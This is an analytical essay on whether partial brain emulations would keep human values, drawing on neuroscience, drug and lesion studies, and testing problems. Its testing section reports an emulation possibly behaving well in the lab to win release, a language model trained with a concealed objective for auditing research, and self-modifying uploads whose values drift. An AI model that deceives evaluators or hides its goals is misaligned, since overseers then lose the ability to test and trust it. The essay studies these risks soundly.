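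A human emulation would probably be worse off on both counts. The unknown parts would include rules for learning, which a connectome hardly constrains. Nobody can write down the task of a whole human brain, so a project would have to use a substitute, such as imitating recorded behaviour or doing well at intellectual work. Scores for intellectual work are easy to collect, and investors would want them to rise. A project that used them might not notice or mind that it was replacing human methods with non-human ones.

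Researchers could reduce the problem by training small parts of the emulation on measurements of their biological counterparts. The memo on emulation and the AI transition describes a dataset in which each entry records a neuron's type and state, the inputs it received and how its state changed over some period. Researchers could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and examine them at set times. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. No one knows how many an emulation would need, and neurons in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain. But errors in such data would not be biased towards whatever made the whole system more useful.

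### Human for 30 seconds

Benson-Tilsen illustrates his worry with an emulation that is just like a person for about 30 seconds and then slowly diverges. Engineers have replaced the brain's unknown learning rules with rules that work about as well but are not human. The substitution hardly shows in the first half-minute because learning matters little over so short a time. Over the following hours and days, the substitute rules determine what the emulation remembers and which concepts it forms, and it becomes an increasingly alien intelligence.

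An emulation could also drift for a simpler reason, which is that small errors can grow. Suppose its activity starts out 0.1% wrong and the error doubles every three seconds. After t seconds the error is

e(t) = 0.1% × 2^(t/3)

This gives an error of 3.2% after 15 seconds and 102% after 30, by which time the emulation's activity is no longer a useful guide to what the original brain would have done. The numbers are only illustrative, but extra precision would help little. If the starting error were 1,000 times smaller, the emulation would stay accurate for only about 30 seconds longer.

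Errors need not grow like this. One forum commenter expected the brain's own feedback to damp out small errors, and guessed that people already rely on this feedback to keep their thoughts stable. Suppose that every three seconds, feedback halves the existing error and the model's flaws add another 0.1%. The error then levels off at 0.2%.

No one knows which of these pictures better describes a human brain. Some models of neural networks are chaotic when left alone but stop being chaotic when they receive strong enough input, as in *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced firing-rate networks*. If brains are similar, an emulation might be more stable when it is interacting with the outside world than when it is left alone. Errors may also fail to spread. In the analysis in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, stimulating one small circuit had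 little effect on neurons outside it, even though short paths connect almost any two neurons in the fly's brain. But that analysis treats the brain as a linear system, which cannot be chaotic, so it is weak evidence about whether errors grow.

Some of the brain's feedback also depends on plasticity. Neurons that have been too active or too quiet for a while adjust their own properties to bring their activity back towards normal, a process called homeostatic plasticity. A frozen emulation would leave this out. It would keep fast feedback, such as excited neurons activating others that inhibit them, but might lack the slower kind that prevents gradual drift.

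An emulation would not become inhuman just because its errors grew rapidly. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard allows random errors smaller than the brain's own noise, and these only change which human thought comes next. A wrong learning rule is more serious because it pushes the emulation in the same direction every time and changes what kinds of thought are likely.

Feedback would not necessarily correct a wrong rule either. A thermostat with the wrong setting holds a room steadily at the wrong temperature, and an emulation whose target activity levels came from faulty training might hold its activity just as steadily at the wrong levels. Another participant in the same forum discussion suggested that a flawed emulation might seem like a tired or drunk person. The first commenter replied that tiredness and alcohol act on a brain that still follows its normal rules, whereas a flaw in an emulation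 could distort the rules themselves. The memo on emulation and the AI transition takes a middle position, comparing slightly wrong learning rules to long-term drug use but allowing that they might also push an emulation into states that no living brain could reach.

### Training a cheaper copy

Machine learning can also replace the parts of an emulation that researchers did measure, if developers distil the whole emulation into a smaller network. The main attraction is lower cost. If Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power the brain needs is right, a distilled copy would need about 15 H100 chips running at the speed they reach in brain simulations, instead of around 20,000. It might need even fewer, because it could rely on dense matrix multiplication, which those chips do fastest.

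Collecting training data on long stretches of behaviour would be the expensive part. Even at five times human speed, 1,000 hours of emulated thought would cost $8 million. Those hours contain 120,000 separate half-minutes but only about six weeks. A network trained on them might predict the person's next half-minute very well yet have almost no evidence about how the person changes over a month. One year-long example would cost about $70 million and take ten weeks to produce.

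A distilled emulation is another simulation, since its training rewards the right outputs regardless of how it produces them. It therefore has some of the weaknesses of a language model trained on someone's diary. But unlike with a diary, developers could keep getting new training data by questioning the original emulation. If the distilled copy did badly on childhood memories, they could ask the emulation about its childhood and train the copy on the answers. They could not, however, make the copy more faithful to the person than the emulation was. The copy's training data would reflect any inhuman learning rule introduced during gap-filling, and the copy would add errors of its own.

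Distillation would also make Benson-Tilsen's pipeline easier to run. Once a mind has been distilled into an ordinary neural network, developers can keep training it for whatever work they want, at a tiny fraction of the emulation's cost. According to the memo on emulation and the AI transition, even distilled emulations would probably never compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, which would weaken the commercial reason for making them. But a copy that runs on 15 chips would be much easier to steal or hide than the original emulation.

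## Would a partial emulation have human values?

A partial emulation could still have human values if the missing parts of the brain had little to do with them. Whether it would have them therefore depends largely on which parts make people care about one another, hold back from doing harm and want ordinary things. It also matters whether a brain can be intelligent without those parts.

Steven Byrnes thinks that intelligence and basic motives depend on different parts of the brain, and that people will copy the parts responsible for intelligence first. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, and his is the most developed account of how a brain model could be capable but lack human values.

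### Learning and steering

In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part "learns from scratch". The parts that do form the learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random, so its outputs are useless early in life and gradually become useful with experience.

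The steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) follows rules that come from evolution. Byrnes compares them to the part of a tax program that specifies which forms California requires. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another makes a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead, since the shape may be a bird.

The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem by sending it reward signals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status, which is why similar learning algorithms produce very different animals. But the steering subsystem has no concept of debt or popularity. A goal such as getting out of debt combines concepts learned by the cortex with drives from the steering subsystem.

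Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three categories. The first contains what general intelligence requires, perhaps including curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to speech. The second contains everything else in the human version, such as compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, disgust and hunger. The third contains drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

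He expects AI developers to combine a copy of the learning subsystem with drives from the first and third categories. They would skip the second because nobody knows how to build compassion and a product can work without it.

The inventor and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in a similar way but is not worried. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that a cortex alone has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. This seems right, and it also applies to partial emulations, since anyone who wanted a cortex model to do work would have to give it some source of motivation.

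### Would the cortex come first?

Byrnes expects the learning subsystem to come first because the cortex is much more uniform than the machinery of the innate drives. Atlases of gene activity in the mouse brain support the anatomical part of this claim. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that the atlases show the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep structures. Different areas of the cortex mostly reuse the same types. Biologists had expected great variety in the cortex, and one estimated that it might contain 1,000 types of neuron.

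Chen and Macosko think this is because innate behaviour needs specialised parts. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while accounting for breathing and what is in the mouth and stomach. The cortex can grow by adding copies of the same units, which may be how the human cortex became twice as large as a chimpanzee's in about six million years.

Their interpretation isn't independent support for Byrnes, since they thank him for inspiring it and for helping with the writing. Cell counts also can't show which neurons matter for compassion. To reproduce it, a project might need to understand most of the thousands of cell types, or only a few dozen, since many may handle functions like swallowing.

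The order also depends on how people copy the brain. A simplified theory would be easier to develop for the cortex, because one theory would cover most of it. The cortex's repetitive structure does little to help with scanning, and the steering subsystem would take less work to scan because it is less than a tenth of the brain. Functionalization would be easier for the cortex, because a team could work out the rules for a few types of cortical neuron and reuse them widely, whereas many types in the steering subsystem are rare and hard to reach.

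Byrnes's order is therefore most convincing for neuromorphic AI, whose designers can choose what to copy from the brain. An emulation made from a scan is more likely to include the whole hypothalamus but get many of its rules wrong.

### Objections from neuroscience

Many neuroscientists distrust divisions between a thinking part of the brain and a feeling part, and *Doubled-Edged Swords in the Biology of Conflict* calls the dichotomy "utterly false". Byrnes does not propose that dichotomy. He also rejects the "triune brain" theory, in which newer, more rational layers sit on top of a reptilian core, and says that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. In his account, the desire to understand the universe depends on innate drives, as hunger does.

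Other objections concern what a cortex could do alone. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* argues that the cortex and the structures beneath it produce thought together. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, point out that every area of the cortex exchanges signals directly with structures below it. They suspect that AI designs modelled on the cortex's hierarchy are missing essential principles. These are good reasons to doubt that a cortex-only model would be very capable, but they are weaker objections to Byrnes, because his learning subsystem includes some structures below the cortex, such as the striatum.

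Research on the lateral hypothalamus complicates attempts to separate the parts of the brain that learn from the parts that drive innate behaviour. Neuroscientists have usually treated this area as a switch for innate behaviour such as feeding. Sharpe (2023) argues that it is also critical for learning about cues related to food, and that it opposes learning about neutral information. Hoang and Sharpe (2021) propose that it does this partly by communicating with the midbrain's dopamine system. Petrovich (2018), in *Lateral Hypothalamus as a Motivation-Cognition Interface in the Control of Feeding Behavior*, is more cautious, noting that it was unclear from studies of learned food cues whether the area handles motivation, learning or both.

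*Balancing acts* describes how the lateral hypothalamus helps an animal choose between feeding, safety and social contact. The drives that intelligence needs may therefore share circuits with drives it doesn't need. A developer who copied this area to improve learning might also copy some of the animal's social priorities. But developers can write their own reward signals instead, as they already do when they train programs to play chess.

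### Intelligent people with unusual motives

Byrnes supports his division with the example of a couple of high-functioning sociopaths he has known well. He says they understood themselves, the world, language and science, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also say what was honourable or just, but honour and justice didn't motivate them. He concludes that intelligence doesn't require the usual social instincts.

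His acquaintances are a very small sample, but larger studies have found similar results. In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled earlier research and found almost no correlation between psychopathic traits and intelligence. However, psychopaths have most of the drives other people have. They get hungry, feel pain and seek status, and they had human childhoods. They show that a person can be intelligent without much compassion, but not that a person can be intelligent without any human drives.

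Another of his examples is S.M., a patient who has lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. According to *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, she handled snakes and spiders without apparent fear and did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant. Her case suggests that one emotion can largely disappear while general intelligence remains, but not that the loss makes someone dangerous to others, since a lack of fear mainly endangers the person herself.

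Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also thinks an emulation could lose its humane values if it lacks any one of many features of the brain. He admits that his examples are rather fanciful and that real cases of brain abnormality would make a better argument. Studies of drugs and brain damage provide some real cases.

### A drug that changes what people want

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported a study of 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They looked for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. Of the patients who took an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of those who did not.

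Nobody assigned the patients to treatments at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the disease alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Weintraub and colleagues later found that newly diagnosed, untreated patients were no more likely than healthy people to report such symptoms.

An emulation could have a similar fault if its makers set the strength of one chemical signal too high throughout the brain. It would have every neuron and connection, and might still talk and plan well, but it could want some things far too much. This is evidence that a small error repeated throughout the brain can change motives.

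The study doesn't show that such an error makes people malicious. The patients had familiar human desires in excess, and about 83% of those taking agonists had none of the four problems. It also can't show how an emulation would respond to an error larger than the effect of any dose a doctor would prescribe.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps people use emotion to make decisions. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, a man who lost this area on both sides at age 35, when surgeons removed a tumour. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and later testing showed that he could reason well about social and moral problems. Yet he went bankrupt, could not keep a job and divorced twice.

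In 1996, a larger study of adult injuries by Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 Vietnam veterans who had penetrating head injuries with 57 uninjured veterans. Those with ventromedial damage scored modestly higher for aggression than both the uninjured men and those with damage elsewhere, mostly because of verbal confrontations. A later review by Brower and Price reported that about 14% of the men with frontal injuries got into fights or damaged property, compared with about 4% of the uninjured men.

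Damage in infancy may have worse effects than damage in adulthood. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex before the age of 16 months. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities and had grown up in stable homes, but they lied and stole, and neither responded well to attempts to change their behaviour. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems.

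The two kinds of damage resemble two ways of making a partial emulation. Scanning an adult and failing to reproduce part of the brain might produce something like EVR, who still knew what he had learned about right and wrong but made disastrous decisions. Training an incomplete brain model from scratch might produce something more like Anderson's patients, who seem never to have properly learned right from wrong.

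This comparison shouldn't carry much weight. Two patients can't show how often early damage has these effects, and doctors are more likely to notice patients who behave badly. Injured people also keep a working hypothalamus and the rest of their cortex, and their brains have years to adapt.

The frontal evidence also complicates Byrnes's picture, because the ventromedial prefrontal cortex belongs to his learning subsystem. A project could reproduce the hypothalamus perfectly and still lose humane behaviour by getting part of the cortex wrong or connecting its regions badly. Intelligence and values are separate in these patients, but the separation does not match the one between cortex and hypothalamus.

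### The price of a stranger's pain

Drugs can also change how much people care about harming others. In a 2015 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave 175 healthy people one dose of citalopram (an antidepressant that affects serotonin), levodopa (which raises dopamine), or a placebo. The participants then chose between options that paired different amounts of money with different numbers of painful electric shocks, given either to themselves or to a stranger.

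| Treatment | Paid to avoid one shock to oneself | Paid to spare a stranger one shock |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | About 35p | About 44p |
| Citalopram | About 60p | About 73p |
| Levodopa | About 35p | About 35p |

The experiment assigned drugs at random, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than the Parkinson's study. It shows that changing brain chemistry can alter how much weight people give to someone else's pain, even when no circuit is missing. An emulation with the wrong chemical settings might therefore make different moral choices from the original person.

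In the experiment, citalopram made participants more reluctant to cause harm. Levodopa removed the extra concern they had shown for the stranger, but they still gave up money to protect that person. These results don't show that errors usually make people worse. The stakes were also small and a single dose wears off within hours, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen if an emulation had the wrong settings for years.

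Chen and Macosko cite case reports of patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated parts of the midbrain or hypothalamus. The cases suggest that these areas can trigger complex social emotions, but they don't show that the areas contain the whole emotion, since stimulating them also affects the cortex.

### Bodies, hormones and childhoods

An emulation could have every neuron and still lack the signals a brain normally gets from a body. *The embodied brain* discusses research that links care, fear and rage to networks in and around the brainstem and hypothalamus. These networks are closely connected to the hormonal and immune systems and to the nerves that control the heart and gut.

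An emulation has no stomach or glands, so its makers must decide what signals its brain receives. If the model received no signs of food, a faithfully emulated hypothalamus might respond as though the person were starving. Byrnes notes that an undernourished animal feels hungry, finds food more rewarding and becomes less sensitive to pain. A project could prevent this by sending the brain model the signals of a well-fed body. Realistic hormones would be harder to simulate, because they change a person's priorities over months and years. According to Chen and Macosko, puberty, body fat and social dominance can alter the balance between competing drives.

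People with severe spinal injuries provide some reassurance, because they may lose nearly all feeling below the neck yet remain recognisably themselves. Early interviews suggested that their emotions became weaker, but later studies have mostly failed to confirm this. However, their hormones still reach the brain, so they are much less cut off from their bodies than an emulation would be.

Upbringing matters more for some partial emulations than for others. A scanned adult has already had a childhood, and the wiring should preserve much of what that person learned. If a developer trains an emulated piece of cortex from scratch, it will have had no parents or friends unless the developer simulates them.

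The best evidence on what children lose without a normal upbringing comes from a project in Bucharest, where researchers randomly assigned half of 136 young children living in institutions to foster care. At three and a half, about half of the children assigned to foster care had a secure attachment to a carer, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to stay in institutions. At four and a half, the foster group's average IQ was about eight points higher.

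Deprivation therefore harmed ability and attachment together, which counts against the idea that a mind without a childhood would be just as intelligent but lack affection. But a developer might avoid the loss of ability by training the model on text and problems instead of raising it, since language models have learned a great deal without a childhood.

Relationships in adult life also restrain people. Byrnes points out that someone with little compassion may behave well to win allies. An emulation that depended on others might do the same, but its good behaviour would then last only as long as it needed them.

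### How much can go wrong?

Daniel Eth is more optimistic about small errors. He thinks an emulation might tolerate them because the brain is resilient to small perturbations, but he sees no reason to expect the same of de novo AI.

Brains tolerate a lot of damage. The movement problems of Parkinson's disease typically appear only after a patient has lost about 30% of the dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain, according to Chen and Macosko. In Alzheimer's disease, doctors can reliably detect problems with the hippocampus once about 20–30% of an abundant type of neuron there has been lost. Some people even live fairly normal lives with half a brain. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had one hemisphere removed in childhood to treat epilepsy, and found that the networks in the remaining hemisphere were organised much like anyone else's.

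Emotions can survive brain damage too. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and two other people without working amygdalae to inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. A person who seems fearless can therefore still feel fear without a working amygdala.

Most people with altered brains do not become violent. In 2011, Seena Fazel and colleagues examined Swedish records of nearly 23,000 people with traumatic brain injuries. About 8.8% were convicted of a violent crime after the injury, compared with 3% of the general population sample. The adjusted odds were 3.3 times as high for injured people as for the general population, but only twice as high as for their uninjured siblings. Family background or earlier behaviour therefore explained part of the difference.

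These findings support Eth for some errors but not for others. If an emulation lost a few neurons at random in each part of the brain, the remaining neurons could probably make up for the loss. But a mistake in the rule for one type of neuron would affect every neuron of that type at once, leaving no healthy ones to compensate. Drugs are a better model for this kind of error than scattered injuries, because a drug acts on the same receptor in many places.

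The steering subsystem may also have less redundancy. Chen and Macosko think it has only enough duplicate neurons to survive injury and keep its signals clear, far fewer than the cortex has. Losing 30% of a group of a few thousand neurons means losing only several hundred to a thousand or so, and a scan that was accurate overall could miss that many without its makers noticing.

When a person loses brain tissue in childhood, the rest of the brain also has years to reorganise. A frozen emulation can't do this, and one that learns by the wrong rules might drift further from the original person instead of recovering. Eth's argument is about minor mistakes in an otherwise complete emulation, so it provides little reassurance about a system that never had the circuits for compassion.

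### How ability and values could separate

For a partial emulation to be capable but inhumane, several things would have to be true together:

- The parts that produce intelligence would have to work without the parts that produce care and restraint, or with a cheap substitute for them.
- The project would have to omit those humane parts, or get them wrong in a way that the rest of the brain could not correct.
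- What the original person had learned about right and wrong would have to be missing or too weak to guide behaviour without them.
- Something would still have to motivate the system, such as surviving human drives or a reward that its developers had written.

Human cases make the first condition plausible for particular feelings, such as compassion or fear. They give much less support for removing most human drives at once, because no patient has lived a capable life without most of those drives. The second condition is plausible for the steering subsystem, because its many cell types make its rules hard to learn, but researchers don't yet know how accurate those rules must be. The third condition is doubtful for a scanned adult, who would begin with a lifetime of habits. A determined developer could easily meet the fourth.

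The most worrying case is a cortex model that developers train from scratch with a reward they choose. It might satisfy all four conditions without anyone intending harm. A nearly complete emulation of a decent adult would probably keep many of that person's values at first, even with some errors. It could still be impulsive, distressed or unusually indifferent to other people, even if its intelligence were normal.

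## Why would such an agent be hard to test and predict?

Suppose a project runs a partial emulation of a woman who volunteered for a scan. The emulation sounds like her, remembers her wedding and can do most of her old job. Testers could learn a lot about it in an afternoon by saving its state, asking it a question, restoring the saved state and asking again in different words, which nobody can do with a living person. Salamon saw this as an advantage of emulation, since a project could boot up the same mind repeatedly and then give it a carefully chosen role.

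An afternoon of tests would expose large gaps in memory or reasoning, but it would reveal much less about why the emulation had behaved well, or how it would behave a year later or in an untested situation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field of brain emulation lacks standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They want future tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, as well as predictions of neural activity.

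### Faults that take weeks to appear

An emulation with a faulty learning rule might seem normal for its first hour and then change over the following months. *A Review of Accelerated Long-Term Forgetting in Epilepsy* (Mameniškienė, Puteikis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in some people with epilepsy, whose memory is normal for up to an hour but then fades unusually fast over hours and days. Doctors usually test long-term memory by asking a patient to recall something after 20 to 30 minutes. *Adaptation of the Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test and Logical Memory Subtest* cites a study in which patients with temporal lobe epilepsy who had complained about their memory did normally on the standard tests but were significantly impaired three weeks later.

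Unlike those patients, who had noticed that something was wrong, an emulation might not notice its own drift, and its makers would have to guess how long to keep monitoring it.

They would also need many trials, because a fault might cause trouble only occasionally. If each trial has an independent probability p of revealing the fault, the probability that n trials all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To have only a 5% chance of missing a fault, testers need about 3/p trials, where p is the probability that the fault appears in any one trial. A fault that appears in 1 in 100 month-long trials therefore requires about 300 trials. If the agent ran at five times human speed on 20,000 chips, running these trials one after another would take five years and cost about $1.75 billion. The trials would still not reveal faults that take two months to appear.

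Testers might also have nothing to compare the results with. Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could check the emulation's behavior in its second month against what the woman would have done. Healthy people also change, so if the emulation grew colder over a year, testers might not be able to tell whether the cause was a faulty learning rule or a bad year.

A better approach would be to look for the fault directly. An emulation's synapses are numbers in a computer, so testers could see exactly how each one changed in an hour and compare this with living neurons given the same stimulation. This might reveal even a small error in the rule for changing synapses long before it affected behaviour. But the comparison requires good data on how real synapses change, and such data hardly exist. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene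 favour using tests of function to decide which details a model needs. Short tests will tend to favour leaving out details that matter only in the long run.

Tests on small pieces of brain might also miss faults in the whole. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, asked how one could specify a simulated brain accurate enough not to be "crazy or psychotic". In a discussion on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, he worried that tests of individual cortical columns could miss small differences that together made schizophrenia 80% likely. But he thought it very possible that the whole simulation would be faithful if competent testers found no differences in how the columns behaved.

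### What a normal score means

Even people can score normally on tests despite a serious problem, as EVR did after his frontal lobe surgery. Neuropsychologists call this pattern the frontal lobe paradox. According to *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, such patients can describe a sensible plan but fail to carry it out, perhaps because everyday life lacks the clear rules of a test. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes an architect with frontal damage who scored at or above average on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire.

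Psychologists know from experience what their tests usually predict about people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this knowledge doesn't automatically carry over to AI. They compare assuming that it does to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

A test that works equally well for two groups has a property called measurement invariance:

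F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, g for the group, and F for the distribution of answers. The equation means that subjects with the same amount of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If this doesn't hold between people and machines, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in machines, if they have it at all.

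Personality questionnaires illustrate the problem. They usually mix items such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". Anxious people tend to agree with the first and disagree with the second. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate a respondent's personality from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. They modelled each answer as

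answer = midpoint + k × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

where k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them in the same direction.

One study compared 56 language models with 20,993 people on a test of five personality traits. Correlations between average answers to ordinary and reversed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

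Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. Such a model can look quite normal. The neuroticism scale has 33 ordinary items and 27 reversed ones, each with answers from 1 to 5. If a model always answers 4, the reversed items count as 2, and its average score is

(33 × 4 + 27 × 2) ÷ 60 = 3.1

Sühr and colleagues cite a human sample in which the averages for five similar traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A machine that ignored every question could therefore seem to have an ordinary personality.

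Strict measurement invariance may be too demanding. *GYROval* (2026) points out that a well-known index of human values fails to meet it even between countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. A more practical check is whether scores predict behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes comparing models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in realistic tasks. Sühr and colleagues report that the scores failed this check.

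Language models are an imperfect guide to emulations. A complete emulation should do as well as any person on measurement invariance, because it would answer for the same reasons a person does. Meyer and colleagues also found less bias in the most capable language models, though overall it did not fall to human levels.

But a partial emulation might answer a questionnaire from memory. If the woman thought of herself as gentle, her emulation might say it was gentle even if it lacked the circuits that had made her so. Recalibrating the test would require a varied sample of emulations, and a project with one emulation can't get such a sample by copying it, since every copy would have the same faults.

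### Reading human motives into behaviour

People readily see motives in things that have none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Of 34 viewers who said what happened in it, 33 described the shapes as living things. The Eon Systems video of a virtual fly drew millions of views and some euphoria, according to the Carboncopies Foundation, even though ready-made software produced the fly's walking. An emulation that spoke in a familiar voice and remembered its old friends would make a much stronger impression.

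People predict each other fairly well partly because their brains are alike. A partial emulation would share much of that machinery, so assuming that it has human motives sometimes works. The assumption fails where a missing or faulty part matters. For example, the woman may have refused to hurt people partly because their pain distressed her. Her emulation might say, as she did, that it would hate to hurt anyone, but feel no distress. Her friends would expect it to refuse a cruel order, and they might be wrong.

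Asking the emulation to explain itself would help only a little. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. People also give wrong explanations of their own behaviour, but a partial emulation could give a familiar human explanation for something no human brain does.

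The agent might also mislead testers deliberately, which an emulation of an adult would already know how to do. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, note that an emulation could behave well in the laboratory to improve its chances of release, just as a prisoner can follow the rules without sharing the prison's aims.

### Speed, copies and self-improvement

Some of an emulation's circumstances would have no human precedent. At five times human speed, a colleague's two-second pause would last ten seconds for the emulation, and an eight-hour night would last 40 hours. In a talk that Gizmodo reported on, Anders Sandberg discussed whether emulations should have a right to live in real time, so that they could interact properly with the rest of society.

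Copying would cause other difficulties. On a human committee, sensible members can outvote one with poor judgement, but copies of one emulation would tend to make the same mistakes. They might also trust each other more than strangers would, so testing one copy wouldn't show how 100 would behave together. Salamon described saving an emulation when it was most productive and restarting it from that point whenever its mood changed. No one knows what working that way would do to a human mind.

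Self-modification is the hardest case to predict. One forum writer considered uploads that try to become more intelligent by repeatedly copying themselves with random changes and keeping the most intelligent copies. Their values would probably shift as well, because nobody understands the brain well enough to change intelligence alone.

A simple calculation illustrates how much this might matter. Suppose each change that the uploads keep shifts some value, such as concern for strangers, by 1% of its original strength. If the shifts are equally likely to go up or down, the typical total after 100 changes is

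√100 × 1% = 10%

If every change that raises intelligence also weakens that concern, the total loss is 100% and none of the concern remains. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a consistent side effect is much worse than a random one.

The forum writer also pointed out that the people involved would not be typical. Early scanning would be destructive and perhaps very risky, so the first volunteers might be unusually willing to take risks. Most random changes to a brain would harm it, so making such changes would create many psychologically broken copies. Uploads horrified by this would stop, and only those who weren't would continue the work.

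The writer suggested leaving long gaps between rounds so that the improved minds could look for ways to limit further drift. This would work only if no competitor pressed ahead in the meantime, which is why the writer preferred strict regulation or a monopoly. The computing power needed to run emulations might also slow the process. Assessing a mind's intelligence takes time, and each copy might need 20,000 chips, though the writer assumed that computing power would be plentiful.

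A partial emulation would have less margin for error, because its values might be wrong before it changed anything. Salamon warned that once people start editing brains, they "can become inhuman fast". Each edit would also make earlier test results less relevant. Repeating the 300 month-long trials after each of 100 changes would cost about $175 billion, so a project would have to rely on shorter tests.

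### Is a brain model easier to inspect?

Developers can read every variable in a brain model, as they can in an artificial neural network, but working out what the variables mean is harder.

Testers of a brain model could draw on decades of neuroscience. Biologists know, for example, that certain neurons in the hypothalamus drive hunger. In 2011, Yexica Aponte and colleagues used light to activate hundreds of these neurons in well-fed mice, and the mice started eating within minutes. If a brain model copied such neurons faithfully, testers could watch them or switch them off and have some idea of what to expect. Nobody has comparable knowledge of where to look in a newly trained language model.

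This advantage is greatest for innate drives. If Steven Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, its neurons don't have standard meanings that researchers could look up, and a plan to deceive someone might involve different cells in different people. Neuroscience would also offer little guidance on parts that machine learning had filled in. Max Schons concedes in his essay for Asimov Press that scientists don't yet understand how the firing of neurons relates to personality. An accurate copy would not be enough to explain this, since Jonas and Kording could not explain even a games console's processor from an accurate simulation of it.

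Researchers have made faster progress on identifying the concepts that artificial networks learn. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found features that represented Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. However, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

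Inspection can also uncover hidden motives. In another 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Part of the successful teams' advantage came from the training data, and an emulation's makers would have no such record of the original person's upbringing.

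Researchers could try similar methods on an emulation, but each experiment would cost far more. A million ten-second exchanges with an emulation running at five times human speed would cost about $22 million, compared with a few thousand dollars at most for a million short answers from a language model. For now, artificial networks are probably easier to inspect for beliefs and plans, though a faithful brain model might be easier to inspect for hunger, fear and other basic drives. An accurate brain model could eventually change this, since it would let neuroscientists run experiments that are impossible on living people.

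### The moral limit on testing

More experiments would help with most of these problems, but the emulation might suffer in them. Bradley and Saad explore this through Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company makes by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first she is barely coherent. Later, her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and only after further adjustment does she become a capable mind. She malfunctions during much of this process, and the company can't produce a good emulation without running her.

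The company then tests her values. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, exposes her to betrayal and bereavement, and erases her memory and adjusts her brain whenever she makes the wrong choice. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her, including destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her and brainwashing her.

Bradley and Saad set their story in 2080 and don't offer it as a prediction. In it, one stage of the testing lasts about ten million years for Emma and less than two years for everyone else. If each copy of her ran at five times human speed, that stage would require about a million copies and 20 billion of today's chips, roughly 500 times the number forecast to exist at the end of 2026. Early projects could wrong emulations in the same ways, but on a smaller scale.

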